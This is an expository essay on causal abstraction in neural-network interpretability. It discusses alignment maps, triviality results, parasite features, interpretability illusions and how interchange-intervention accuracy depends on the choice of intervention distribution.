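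In this construction, the map does the algorithm's computation. Building it requires already knowing what the algorithm returns for every base and source input, and the network contributes little beyond its ability to produce each answer. The construction closely resembles Putnam's argument. Putnam assumed a rock that never repeats a state, much as the theorem requires that no two inputs share a network state. Either condition lets one label the states in any way.

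Critics could deny any of the five assumptions. Text and digital images satisfy the assumption that all possible inputs can be listed, but the hierarchical equality networks of the DAS experiments don't, because their inputs are vectors of arbitrary real numbers. A critic might also doubt that a language model can produce every word, since a large vocabulary and a comparatively small final layer could leave some words that are never the model's top prediction. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models seem able to produce all their words in practice. A shallow network may have too few layers for an algorithm with many steps, and an untrained network does not solve the task.

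The assumption that different inputs never produce the same hidden activations is the most interesting one to deny, because one might expect a network to compute by discarding what it doesn't need. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality does this. All four units of its first hidden layer are 0 on both (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0). Suppose an algorithm copies the first object into an inner variable, then computes the answer from the copy and the other three objects. Take the base input (0,1,0,0). Swapping in the copy from the source (0,0,0,0) leaves it at 0, so the first pair still differs and the algorithm outputs no. Swapping in the copy from the source (1,1,0,0) changes it to 1, so the first pair matches and the algorithm outputs yes. But the two sources produce identical hidden activations, so a swap in either hidden layer has the same effect whichever source it uses, and no alignment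 map can make this algorithm fit the network.

Trained networks seem to discard less information. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained hierarchical equality network and found no two with the same activations. They repeated the check with ten random seeds. They also prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely produce different activations for different inputs when their weights are random, if one treats activations as exact real numbers.

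A critic can also accept all five assumptions and still reject the conclusion by arguing that a map of this kind shouldn't be allowed. Most philosophical replies to triviality take this form.

### Training the maps

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To see what training could find, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: the identity map, which requires each variable to correspond to a group of individual units; rotations, as in DAS; and reversible neural networks, which can transform activations nonlinearly and still have an exact inverse. They scored each map on interventions held out from training.

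On the hierarchical equality task, rotations reproduced the drop in IIA across layers that DAS had found for the algorithm with B1 and B2. When the maps were reversible networks instead, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. So the original finding about where the network compares the pairs depends on restricting the maps to rotations. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs.

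The second task, the one with two names, is called indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses this to pick the name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with reversible networks as maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes almost perfectly. In a further test on the largest untrained model, this fit did not carry over to names absent from the map's training data.

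A model that can't do the task can have a near-perfect IIA for an algorithm that does it, even though the theorem assumes a network that solves the task. The proof uses that assumption only for runs in which the intervention leaves the activations unchanged. In nearly all the tested swaps, base and source are different sentences, and the map can send their combination to whatever activations produce the right name. Such a model still fails to match the algorithm on ordinary runs, but IIA doesn't reflect this if the sample contains only swaps. A report of high IIA should therefore always include the network's accuracy on ordinary runs.

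The scores of linear maps stayed closer to what the model had learned. The 410-million-parameter model started to do the task at around training step 3,000. A reversible map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before that point, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly with the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model represents the order of the names linearly, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply some of the ability to do the task.

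Their most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. An algorithm they call And-Or computes "the middle pair matches" and "at least one outer pair matches", and returns yes if both are true. Another, And-Or-And, computes "the first and middle pairs both match" and "the middle and last pairs both match", and returns yes if either is true. They trained networks to hold the inner variables of one algorithm or the other in the second layer, then tested that layer for both algorithms.

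| Algorithm trained into the network | Kind of map | IIA for And-Or | IIA for And-Or-And |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or | linear | about 1 | about 0.65 |
| And-Or | reversible network | about 1 | about 1 |
| And-Or-And | linear | about 0.75 | about 1 |
| And-Or-And | reversible network | about 1 | about 1 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while the more flexible maps could not distinguish the two algorithms. This is good evidence against unrestricted maps, because we know the correct answer here. It is weaker evidence that linear maps are right in general, because the researchers had trained each variable into its own group of units, which is the easiest arrangement for a linear map to find. The experiment can't show how well linear maps would work on a network that stores its variables differently.

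One algorithm fit poorly under every kind of map, with an IIA of about 50%. It copies the first object of the hierarchical equality task into an inner variable, like the algorithm that cannot fit the hand-built network. The theorem seems to predict a perfect fit, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. With the usual 1.28 million training interventions, the reversible network couldn't get above 0.55 even on its training data, but with only 1,000 it got above 0.99. Since they had found no collisions, the most likely explanation is that the information is present but the map lacked the capacity to extract it for so many inputs.

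They also measured distances between activations. At the input, the closest two examples that agreed on both comparisons were about half as far apart as the closest two that disagreed on at least one. By the third layer, they were about 45 times closer together. The network had shrunk the differences that no longer mattered for its answer until they were very hard to recover, but it hadn't erased them. If this is common, we can learn something about what the network has kept in usable form from how much effort it takes to find a map, though not from the mere existence of one.

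Geiger and colleagues draw on these experiments to suggest that the maps behind the theorem are too contrived to find in practice. They write that the required interventions "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks. Among the algorithms tested, that is true only of the one that copies the first object. Reversible networks fitted the two other algorithms for hierarchical equality and the one for the two names well on interventions outside their training data, sometimes even when the network being explained had random weights. So we can't count on the difficulty of training to rule out unwanted maps.

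### The same model with different variables

A small example from Geiger and colleagues makes it easier to judge what an invertible map can do. Alongside the algorithm for hierarchical equality, in which C = same(B1, B2), consider a model with the same inputs and these rules:

- D1 = same(A1, A2)
- D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4)), computed in one step from the four inputs
- C = D2

Here D1 = B1 and D2 = same(B1, B2). This translation is invertible, since B1 = D1 and B2 = same(D1, D2). The original algorithm is an abstraction of the new model under this translation.

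The drawback is that setting one variable of the algorithm now requires changing two variables of the new model. In the original algorithm, setting B1 to 0 leaves B2 alone and makes C equal to same(0, B2), which is 1 exactly when the second pair does not match. To get this effect in the new model, one must fix D1 at 0 and also replace D2's rule with the exclusive or (XOR) of A3 and A4. (The replacement printed in the paper, with D1 fixed at 1 and D2 = same(A3, A4), appears to be the one for setting B1 to 1.) Fixing D1 alone does not change the answer, because C depends only on D2. The replacement rule for D2 also compares the second pair, which the new model never does as a separate step.

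Geiger and colleagues expect many people to feel strongly that a system built like this does not implement the original algorithm. But testing whether interventions match cannot settle this, because every intervention on the algorithm has an exact counterpart in the system. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that an abstraction can be carried over to a re-parameterised version of the low-level model, and that exact agreement leaves open where each high-level variable is represented. To say that the system lacks B2, one needs a reason to prefer D1 and D2 as its real variables.

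### Only linear maps

The most common policy is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. This is justified by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. The hypothesis is plausible because each unit starts from a weighted sum of the units before it, so it can pick out information that lies along a direction, while information encoded nonlinearly would need further processing first. Neuroscientists often make a similar assumption when they relate recordings of brain activity to computational models.

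Linear maps also exclude the re-carved model, at least in a simple network. Suppose D1 and D2 are two numbers in a layer, and the network answers yes when D2 is above some cut-off. Under a linear map, D2 is a weighted sum of a part that stands for B1 and a part that stands for B2. After a swap, the network would have to compute same(B1, B2) by comparing a weighted sum with a cut-off. No choice of weights does this, which is why the hand-built network needs its second hidden layer. More generally, a linear map cannot perform the non-linear steps of an algorithm, so the network has to perform them, whereas the maps in the theorem perform those steps themselves.

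One argument against allowing only linear maps is that some networks seem to store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe a case that Csordás and others found in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. If the magnitudes for the first three positions were 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence A, B, A would give 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. The first and third symbols then lie along the same line, so no subspace contains the third symbol alone. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would conclude that the network has no variable for the third symbol, although the network can reproduce that symbol correctly.

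Researchers disagree about how often this happens in large models. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, say that evidence for non-linear encoding is growing, while Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as non-linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix, and some authors list these as non-linear cases. But a linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle and swap everything in it, which is how DAS found variables for months and weekdays in Llama. Other evidence comes from probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. White and others found that non-linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear ones, but a probe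 can detect information that the network never uses. Researchers first reported a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained to play Othello, and later work found a linear one. For language models, the known exceptions give little reason to abandon linear maps, though they show that the restriction rests on an empirical assumption that could be wrong.

The assumption that encoding is linear is hard to check. If we rely on it to interpret interventions, we can't use those same interventions as independent evidence for it. Restricting maps to linear ones doesn't prevent every bad fit either, since *Parasite Features* reports spurious fits under linear maps. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

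### Charging for complexity

One could allow every map and prefer simple ones, instead of drawing a line between linear and non-linear maps. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) proposes this for physical systems in general. Millhouse treats a computational interpretation as two functions, one from states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine, and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. The interpretation must preserve counterfactuals, as Chalmers required. Among the interpretations that meet this requirement, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

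This captures much of what seems wrong with Putnam's rock, where all the structure is in the mapping. It would also let a mildly curved encoding count against an interpretation without ruling it out, so the recurrent networks with their mixed magnitudes need not be a problem.

It is less clear whether a limit on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a map, would exclude the maps in the theorem. Such a map would be enormous as a table with an entry for every base and source, but a short program could generate that table. Given the network and the algorithm, the program could go through the inputs in order, work out the algorithm's answer after each swap, and choose the first unused activations that make the network give that answer. A rotation of a 16-dimensional layer has 120 independent angles, and a program would have to contain all of them to a useful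 precision. The contrived map might therefore have a shorter program than the learned rotation. To prevent this, a researcher would have to include the network and algorithm in the program's length or count its running time, and would have to justify either choice. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so the researcher would also need a substitute, such as the number of layers in the map.

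Ordinary computers give another reason to doubt that the mapping must be simple. An operating system moves data around and stores it in scattered places, so the relation between a program's variables and the machine's physical state can be very complicated, but we still say the machine is running the program.

Interpretability researchers have had a similar debate about probes. A powerful probe may find a property that the network doesn't represent in any usable form, or may memorise the answers. Some researchers subtracted the accuracy a probe could achieve by memorising, some plotted accuracy against complexity, and some measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe along with its errors. Sutter and colleagues observe that the debate was never settled and that alignment maps now revive it. The difficulty is deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Suppose a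 rotation gives one algorithm an IIA of 0.90 and a two-layer reversible map gives its rival 0.97. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine whether the seven-point gain justifies the added complexity.

### Natural parts and representations

Another answer restricts which parts of a system can stand for a variable. Geiger and colleagues mention Godfrey-Smith's suggestion (2009) that an appeal to naturalness could exclude gerrymandered groupings, such as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7". Chalmers had earlier declined to use this argument against Putnam because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. In a neural network, individual units look like the natural parts, but choosing them would bring back the problem that rotations solved. Calling directions natural as well amounts to adopting the linear policy. *Implementation as Resemblance* similarly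 requires a system to resemble a computational architecture that has causal and spatiotemporal features as well as mathematical ones. That should exclude a rock, but it is harder to see how the extra features would help choose between two algorithms that both need a few layers of the same network.

Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla have suggested relying on representation instead. On this view, a state can play the role of B2 only if it represents, independently of the mapping, whether the second pair matches. This would restrict mappings strongly if we had an independent way to find out what inner states represent. We often have one for inputs and outputs, but many philosophers think that a state in between represents what it does because of its causal role in the system. Geiger and colleagues point out that we then need to know which algorithm the system implements before we can identify that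 role, so the restriction can't help us choose the algorithm.

Harding gives three conditions for saying that a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. In the re-carved model, D1 carries perfect information about whether the first pair matches, but the system doesn't use it, because C depends only on D2. That seems a good reason to deny that the system has B1 as a working variable. Geiger and colleagues avoid this conclusion by attributing the content to the whole operation on D1 and D2, and then find that the conditions on information and use are met. So the conditions don't settle which parts may count as representations. They are still useful, because an experimenter can investigate whether the system uses D1 without first choosing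 an algorithm.

### Accepting cheap implementation

Geiger and colleagues count even the unrestricted cases as implementation but set a higher standard for explanation. The 2026 version of their paper defines implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They allow the widest class because even a contrived map gives control: someone who has the map can set B1 without disturbing B2 and get the output that the algorithm predicts. If explaining a system means being able to answer questions about what would happen under interventions, it is hard to say what is missing. But they argue that we usually want an explanation from which we can also learn about behaviour we have not yet observed, which requires the algorithm's variables to be native to how the system works.

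*Computation in Context* (2024) reaches a similar position in philosophy. It argues that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of labelling its states, and that there can be non-arbitrary reasons to choose one labelling over another. Once the labelling is fixed, most systems do not implement most computations, so saying that a system implements a particular computation is no longer trivial.

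I would accept this much less readily if the aim were Putnam's. He was attacking the idea that having a mind consists in implementing the right computation. If that idea is right and implementation depends on a choice of maps, then whether something has a mind depends on that choice too. Researchers who want to understand a network aren't committed to that idea.

However, the argument from control is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can set a layer's activations at will can already make the network give any answer it is able to give. The map in the theorem adds a record of which activations to use for each swap, and compiling that record requires already having the algorithm. The map does give us control, but we would have as much control over a network with random weights. Defining implementation this loosely is harmless as long as nobody treats "the network implements this algorithm"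 as a discovery about the network.

Making the claim relative to a class of maps avoids that mistake and lets us rank claims by strength. An algorithm that fits with no map also fits under rotations, and one that fits under rotations also fits under arbitrary invertible maps, so a fit under a narrower class is a stronger result. It also suggests a minimum standard for the class, which is that trained networks should score clearly higher under it than untrained ones. On the task with two names, linear maps meet this standard for the largest Pythia model, but eight-layer reversible maps do not. Linear maps can also fail it, as they did in the DAS experiments when IIA rose in random networks with very large hidden layers, so researchers have to run the comparison for each network.

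## Models that pass the test through pathways the network does not use

A linear alignment map cannot carry out an algorithm's non-linear steps, but some false descriptions of a network have no non-linear steps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. They imagine a language model that gets English verbs right, so it continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". One of its layers has a direction that controls the number of the verb. Pushing the activations one way along it makes "are" more likely, and pushing them the other way makes "is" more likely. They then add a neuron to that layer whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model gives the same output as the original on every input.

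This model does not use the subject's gender to choose its verbs. But a linear map can combine the inert neuron and the verb-number direction into a single variable. Copying that variable's value from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man changes the verb to "are", as would happen if the model computed verb number from gender.

### How a linear map joins two directions

A discriminative direction separates inputs into two classes. Activations for one class lie above some threshold δ_disc along this direction, and those for the other lie below −δ_disc. A steering direction controls the output. The network gives one kind of answer when activations lie above a threshold δ_steer along it, and the other kind when they lie below −δ_steer. A parasite feature is a variable that uses differences along a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction,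 although the two directions are causally independent in the network.

A state with two numbers shows how this works. Let d be the value of the gender neuron and s the position along the verb-number direction, and let the network answer "are" if s is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so the man's state (d, s) is (−1, −1) and the woman's is (1, −1). Copying d alone from the woman's state into the man's leaves the verb unchanged. But an alignment map can describe the state with the coordinates u = d and v = s − d. This map is linear, and it is invertible because s = u + v. The man's state has u = −1 and v = 0. If we copy u = 1 from the woman's state and keep v = 0, s rises by as much as d. The new state has d = 1 and s = 1, so the network answers "are".

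The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Swapping one coordinate of an invertible linear map measures the difference between source and base along one direction, and adds a vector of that size to the base along another. To build a parasite feature, one measures along the discriminative direction and includes λ times the steering direction in what one adds. In the example, λ is 1. Unlike the maps in the theorem for unrestricted maps, this one needs no record of individual inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

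1. The network has a steering direction for the output behaviour.
2. It has a discriminative direction for the input feature.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the classes are far enough apart, relative to the spread within each class, for one value of λ to work for every swap.

The third condition is easiest to state when the directions are at right angles. A swap between classes covers more than 2δ_disc along the discriminative direction, and λ times this distance must take even the most remote state past the steering threshold. A swap within a class covers at most the spread of that class, and λ times this distance must not take any state across a threshold. Let ε_max be the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction, ε_gap the smallest distance of any state from a steering threshold, and ε_spread the largest spread within a class. Then λ must satisfy

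(ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc) < λ < ε_gap / ε_spread,

and the third condition says that the lower bound is below the upper one. None of the conditions requires the discriminative direction to influence anything when the network runs normally.

The proof also assumes that the high-level model gives the same answers as the network on ordinary runs. The gender algorithm does not, since it predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter" where the network predicts "is". Checking ordinary runs would therefore be enough to reject it. However, that check would not reject a false algorithm that matches the network on ordinary runs, as most of the algorithms researchers propose do.

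Plain rotations are harder to exploit because an intervention that uses one must measure and change the activations along the same direction, and it cannot amplify the change. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees raises s only from −1 to 0, which is not enough to change the verb. If the gender neuron had the values −3 and 3, the same rotation would raise s to 2, which is enough. The version of the theorem that Sutter and colleagues prove for rotations therefore requires a wider separation between the classes.

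### Gender in Pythia and the carry in Llama

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds such variables in real models by comparing plain rotations with a slightly richer map. The richer map rotates all of a layer's activations, applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and then swaps one of those two.

The first experiment tested whether gender could be made to control verb number in Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 others for testing. The richer maps gave strong control in many layers, and plain rotations gave weaker control. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap shifts the relative probability of the two verb forms, so a high score does not guarantee that the preferred verb changes. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the richer map and 2.03 with a rotation, or factors of about 17 and 8.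 In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better, at 2.53 against 2.46, so the extra flexibility isn't always necessary.

When the subjects of the two sentences had the same gender, the training target was to leave the verb unchanged, but the gender algorithm predicts a plural verb when both subjects are women. The experiment therefore shows that a map can give gender control over the verb, but does not show that the whole algorithm fits.

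The second experiment tests a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers that adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a separate variable for whether to carry a one. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but researchers using rotations had not found a carry variable in it. With the richer map, Sutter and colleagues reliably produced the predicted answers on sums outside the training data.

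*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest based on the *MIB* benchmark. The one team that entered the part on locating variables raised its scores with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. A higher score from a richer map could mean that the map found a variable that rotations had missed, or that it assembled one from unrelated parts. *MIB* warns that a model's concepts may not match those a person would use for the task.

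### Checking whether the network uses the variable

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to test what else the same kind of map can do. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the presence of a carry change the answer by n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9, and all of them reached at least 96.6% accuracy. It is implausible that Llama has a variable that adds 7 when the ones digits sum to more than 9, so success with 10 is poor evidence that it has one that adds 10. They could also use the topic of a review to control its predicted sentiment. Swapping between sentences about entertainment and sentences about food shifted the relative probability of "positive" and "negative" 37-fold on average, although the adjectives had not changed. These controls remove the evidence for a carry variable but don't show that there is none, since a model with a real one might allow the other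 shifts too.

The geometry of the two coordinates is more informative. The researchers moved randomly chosen prompts to points across the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Ordinary prompts with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed by 10 only when prompts were moved along the other diagonal. The researchers made the same plot for a variable that Pythia-1B plausibly does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, which determines the form of the verb. In that plot, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

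Copying both coordinates from a prompt with a carry to one without should therefore leave the answer unchanged. The answer changes only if we copy one coordinate and hold the other fixed. Likewise, in the two-number example, copying both u and v from the woman's state gives (1, −1), and the verb is still "is". If the plane contained the variable that the network uses, copying both coordinates should change the answer too.

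Another check is to remove the variable and see whether the network still does the task. Sutter and colleagues deleted the two-dimensional plane from the activations at layer 20, where the carry map worked best.

| Activations removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The plane found for the carry | 98.8% |
| Random planes, average of ten | 99.12% |

Removing the plane caused slightly more errors than removing a random one, but a model that depended on it for carrying would have got many more sums wrong. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the plane, but not that it doesn't use it. Other components can compensate when one is missing, as the researchers note. A network that stores a result twice may also perform just as well after losing one copy. The researchers could not run this test for gender and verb number because the model doesn't do that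 task.

Feucht and colleagues' work on months gives another reason to doubt the carry. They found that the same Llama model combines two numbers in layer 18. If it also does so for these prompts, the sum is already present at layer 20. That would explain why the map can shift the answer by any amount and why removing a supposed carry has so little effect. The model could still have a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in non-linear form.

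### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x
- output = 2·h2 + h3

The unit h1 is disconnected, since it has no effect on the output, and h2 is dormant, since it could change the output but is always 0. The input seems to reach the output through h3. But swapping the activations' component along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also controls the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, this swap changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap works because h1 differs between the two inputs, and swapping along the shared direction uses that difference to change h2, which affects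 the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name comes first. They searched both the block of neurons in layer 8 and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every block and attention head adds its output. Earlier work had found that the layer-8 block contributes little to the task. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name and the share of answers that changed. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed.

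| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the block depended on activations that cannot affect the output, and swapping the whole block did nothing useful. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the block is an illusion, and argued that similar illusions probably exist in most blocks that lie between two parts that exchange information.

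*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the label "illusion". It argues that inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that later weights ignore, and that a genuine representation can lie partly along those directions. The paper applies the removal test to h3, the supposedly faithful direction in the small network. Part of h3 is disconnected, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full increase.

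That figure depends on scale, because Wu and colleagues leave the remaining vector shorter than a unit vector. If one rescales it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, swapping along what is left of either h3 or the illusory direction has its full effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h3 keeps. The test doesn't favour h3 in either case, so the objection stands for this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one.

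The disagreement about GPT-2 is narrower. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, noting that a model can lose half its preference for a name when the probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a shift of about half from one of them is substantial. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the answer changed as predicted in 4% of cases for the block and 70% for the residual stream. Both groups therefore find the information about name order in the residual stream and almost none in the block.

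They differ over how to describe the block. It might contain two subspaces that both encode the order of the names and normally cancel out. Swapping one of them would then reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. That seems a good reason not to conclude that the block learned this role in training. They also admit that they can't define the true explanation, which they would need in order to call another one illusory.

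The carry result makes the problem harder to dismiss, because the map was accurate on new sums and so one can't say that the search failed to find a variable. A parasite feature's discriminative direction can also carry information that the network uses for something else, so it need not be disconnected.

### Activations outside their normal range

The swap in GPT-2's layer-8 block works by activating a direction that ordinary inputs leave nearly constant. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce activations that a network would not produce by itself. Suppose the activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that for almost every shape except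 a box aligned with the axes, some swap of coordinates gives a point outside the shape. They also measured a shift away from normal activations for three common methods, including a variant of DAS.

Many such shifts are harmless because they have no effect on later layers or don't cross any boundary that matters for the output. Others activate a pathway that is normally inactive. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the average difference between classes A and B to a class-B state always makes the network output A. For one of the two class-B inputs, it does so only through a unit that is 0 on every ordinary input. The intervention has the expected effect, but it is little evidence of how the network recognises class A. The altered state can also lead to unexpected outputs. If the network also receives a context input, it still outputs A when the context value is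 low, but outputs C when the value is between 0.75 and 1, although context alone would not produce C in that range.

Grant and colleagues reduce these shifts during training by adding a term to the loss that pulls each altered state towards the average of ordinary states that have the values the high-level model assigns after the swap. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought altered activations closer to normal ones without lowering IIA. In small synthetic networks, alignments that stayed closer to normal activations also tended to work better on classes outside their training data. But they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones, and they argue that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support.

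Staying within the normal range doesn't rule out parasite features either. In the two-number example, the swap turned the man's state into (1, 1), the expected state for a plural feminine subject such as "The women", so the activations are normal for the network but not for the man's sentence. The reverse swap turns the woman's state into (−1, −3), which may well be outside the normal range, but this is harmless because the verb remains "is".

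### Can the missing condition be stated in advance?

Sutter and colleagues define a faithful feature by comparison with a ground-truth algorithm, which a researcher choosing between algorithms does not have. The definition of a parasite feature avoids this problem because it depends on whether the two directions are causally independent. They leave "causally independent" informal and say that defining it for a deep network is not trivial, but they offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient for independence, though not necessary.

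One condition is that the two directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as gender and verb number in English. A competent model should then process them separately. This condition relies on knowing how the task should work and on the model being competent. If a model had learned a spurious association between gender and verb number, it might actually use that association, and the condition would wrongly class a variable that joins the two as a parasite feature. The condition also does not apply to addition, because a carry affects the tens digit.

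The other condition is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the decision boundary along the steering direction. An experimenter can test this without an algorithm in mind, but has to decide what to hold fixed. In the example, changing d while holding s fixed does not change the verb, but changing u while holding v fixed does, even though u and d are the same number. The reason for treating d and s as the real variables has to come from something other than the swap, such as the inert neuron's lack of outgoing connections. For trained networks, Makelov and colleagues appeal to the different jobs that attention heads and blocks of neurons seem to do, and argue that explanations should not mix their activations. The re-carved model of hierarchical equality raised the same difficulty, because interventions alone could not show which variables were the system's own.

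Copying a whole plane avoids that choice, because (u, v) and (d, s) describe the same plane. The test needs only the network and the plane given by the map. It could still reject a real variable if something else in the plane cancelled its effect, so a negative result needs further checking. Requiring a variable to be necessary also needs no prior algorithm, but it is too strict as a general condition. If the network stores a result twice, neither copy is necessary, so both would be excluded.

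A parasite feature lacks a connection, in ordinary runs, between the differences that the variable records and the output that it controls. Makelov and colleagues looked for this connection in the residual stream of GPT-2. Their learned direction clearly separated the two name orders on ordinary inputs. It received output from the attention heads that earlier work had found to steer the model away from the repeated name. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the heads that copy the right name were most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Gathering this evidence doesn't require assuming that a particular high-level model is correct, but it does require a detailed account of the components before and after the variable. Makelov and colleagues had such an account because this task is among the most studied in interpretability.

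## When a model fits only approximately

An imperfect IIA, such as 0.90, is hard to interpret. The high-level model might be right for most inputs and wrong for a few, or it might be a poor description that happened to do well on the swaps researchers chose. To compare rival models on such scores, we need to know how researchers obtained them and whether each miss counts against the model.

### What the score averages over

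Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate agreement using a measure of how similar two states of the high-level model are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the comparisons into one number. In IIA, the similarity measure is whether the outputs match and the statistic is the average, but the researcher still has to choose the distribution, which determines how often each base input, source input and high-level variable appears in the tests.

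The misplaced variable in the hand-built network shows how much the IIA depends on this choice. Tying B1 to the unit h1 and leaving out h2 gave an IIA of 0.69 when all bases and sources were equally likely. In half of those swaps, the first pair matches in both inputs or in neither, so the answer should stay the same, and the network gives the algorithm's answer 87.5% of the time. In the other half, the answer should change, and the network gives the algorithm's answer only 50% of the time. By changing the mix of these two kinds of swap, a researcher could report anything from 0.50 to 0.875 for the same incorrect placement.

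The distribution can also reverse a ranking. Suppose we add a unit with no outgoing connections to the network and tie B1 to that unit instead. A swap then has no effect, so the network agrees with the algorithm whenever the answer should stay the same and never when it should change. Let q be the share of swaps that should change the answer. The scores are

- h1 alone: 0.875 − 0.375q
- the inert unit: 1 − q

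With q at 0.5, h1 scores 0.69 and the inert unit scores 0.50. With q at 0.1, the inert unit scores higher, 0.90 to 0.84, although it plays no part in the computation. The order changes at q = 0.2. Scoring the swaps that should change the answer separately from those that should not would immediately show that the unit is inert.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measured a similar effect in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network that kept some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. One method merged units with learned linear formulas, and another kept the units whose activations varied most. Each test swapped a random selection of the kept units between two images. These are the scores with 128 units kept:

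| Chance of swapping each unit | Merged units | Most variable units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.493 |
| 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.917 |

The order changes, but the first row is effectively a tie because its margin of error is 0.046. The scores change much more. Lowering the chance of swapping each unit from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the number swapped at a time from about 64 to about 13, and the same compressed network goes from agreeing less than half the time to agreeing more than 90% of the time.

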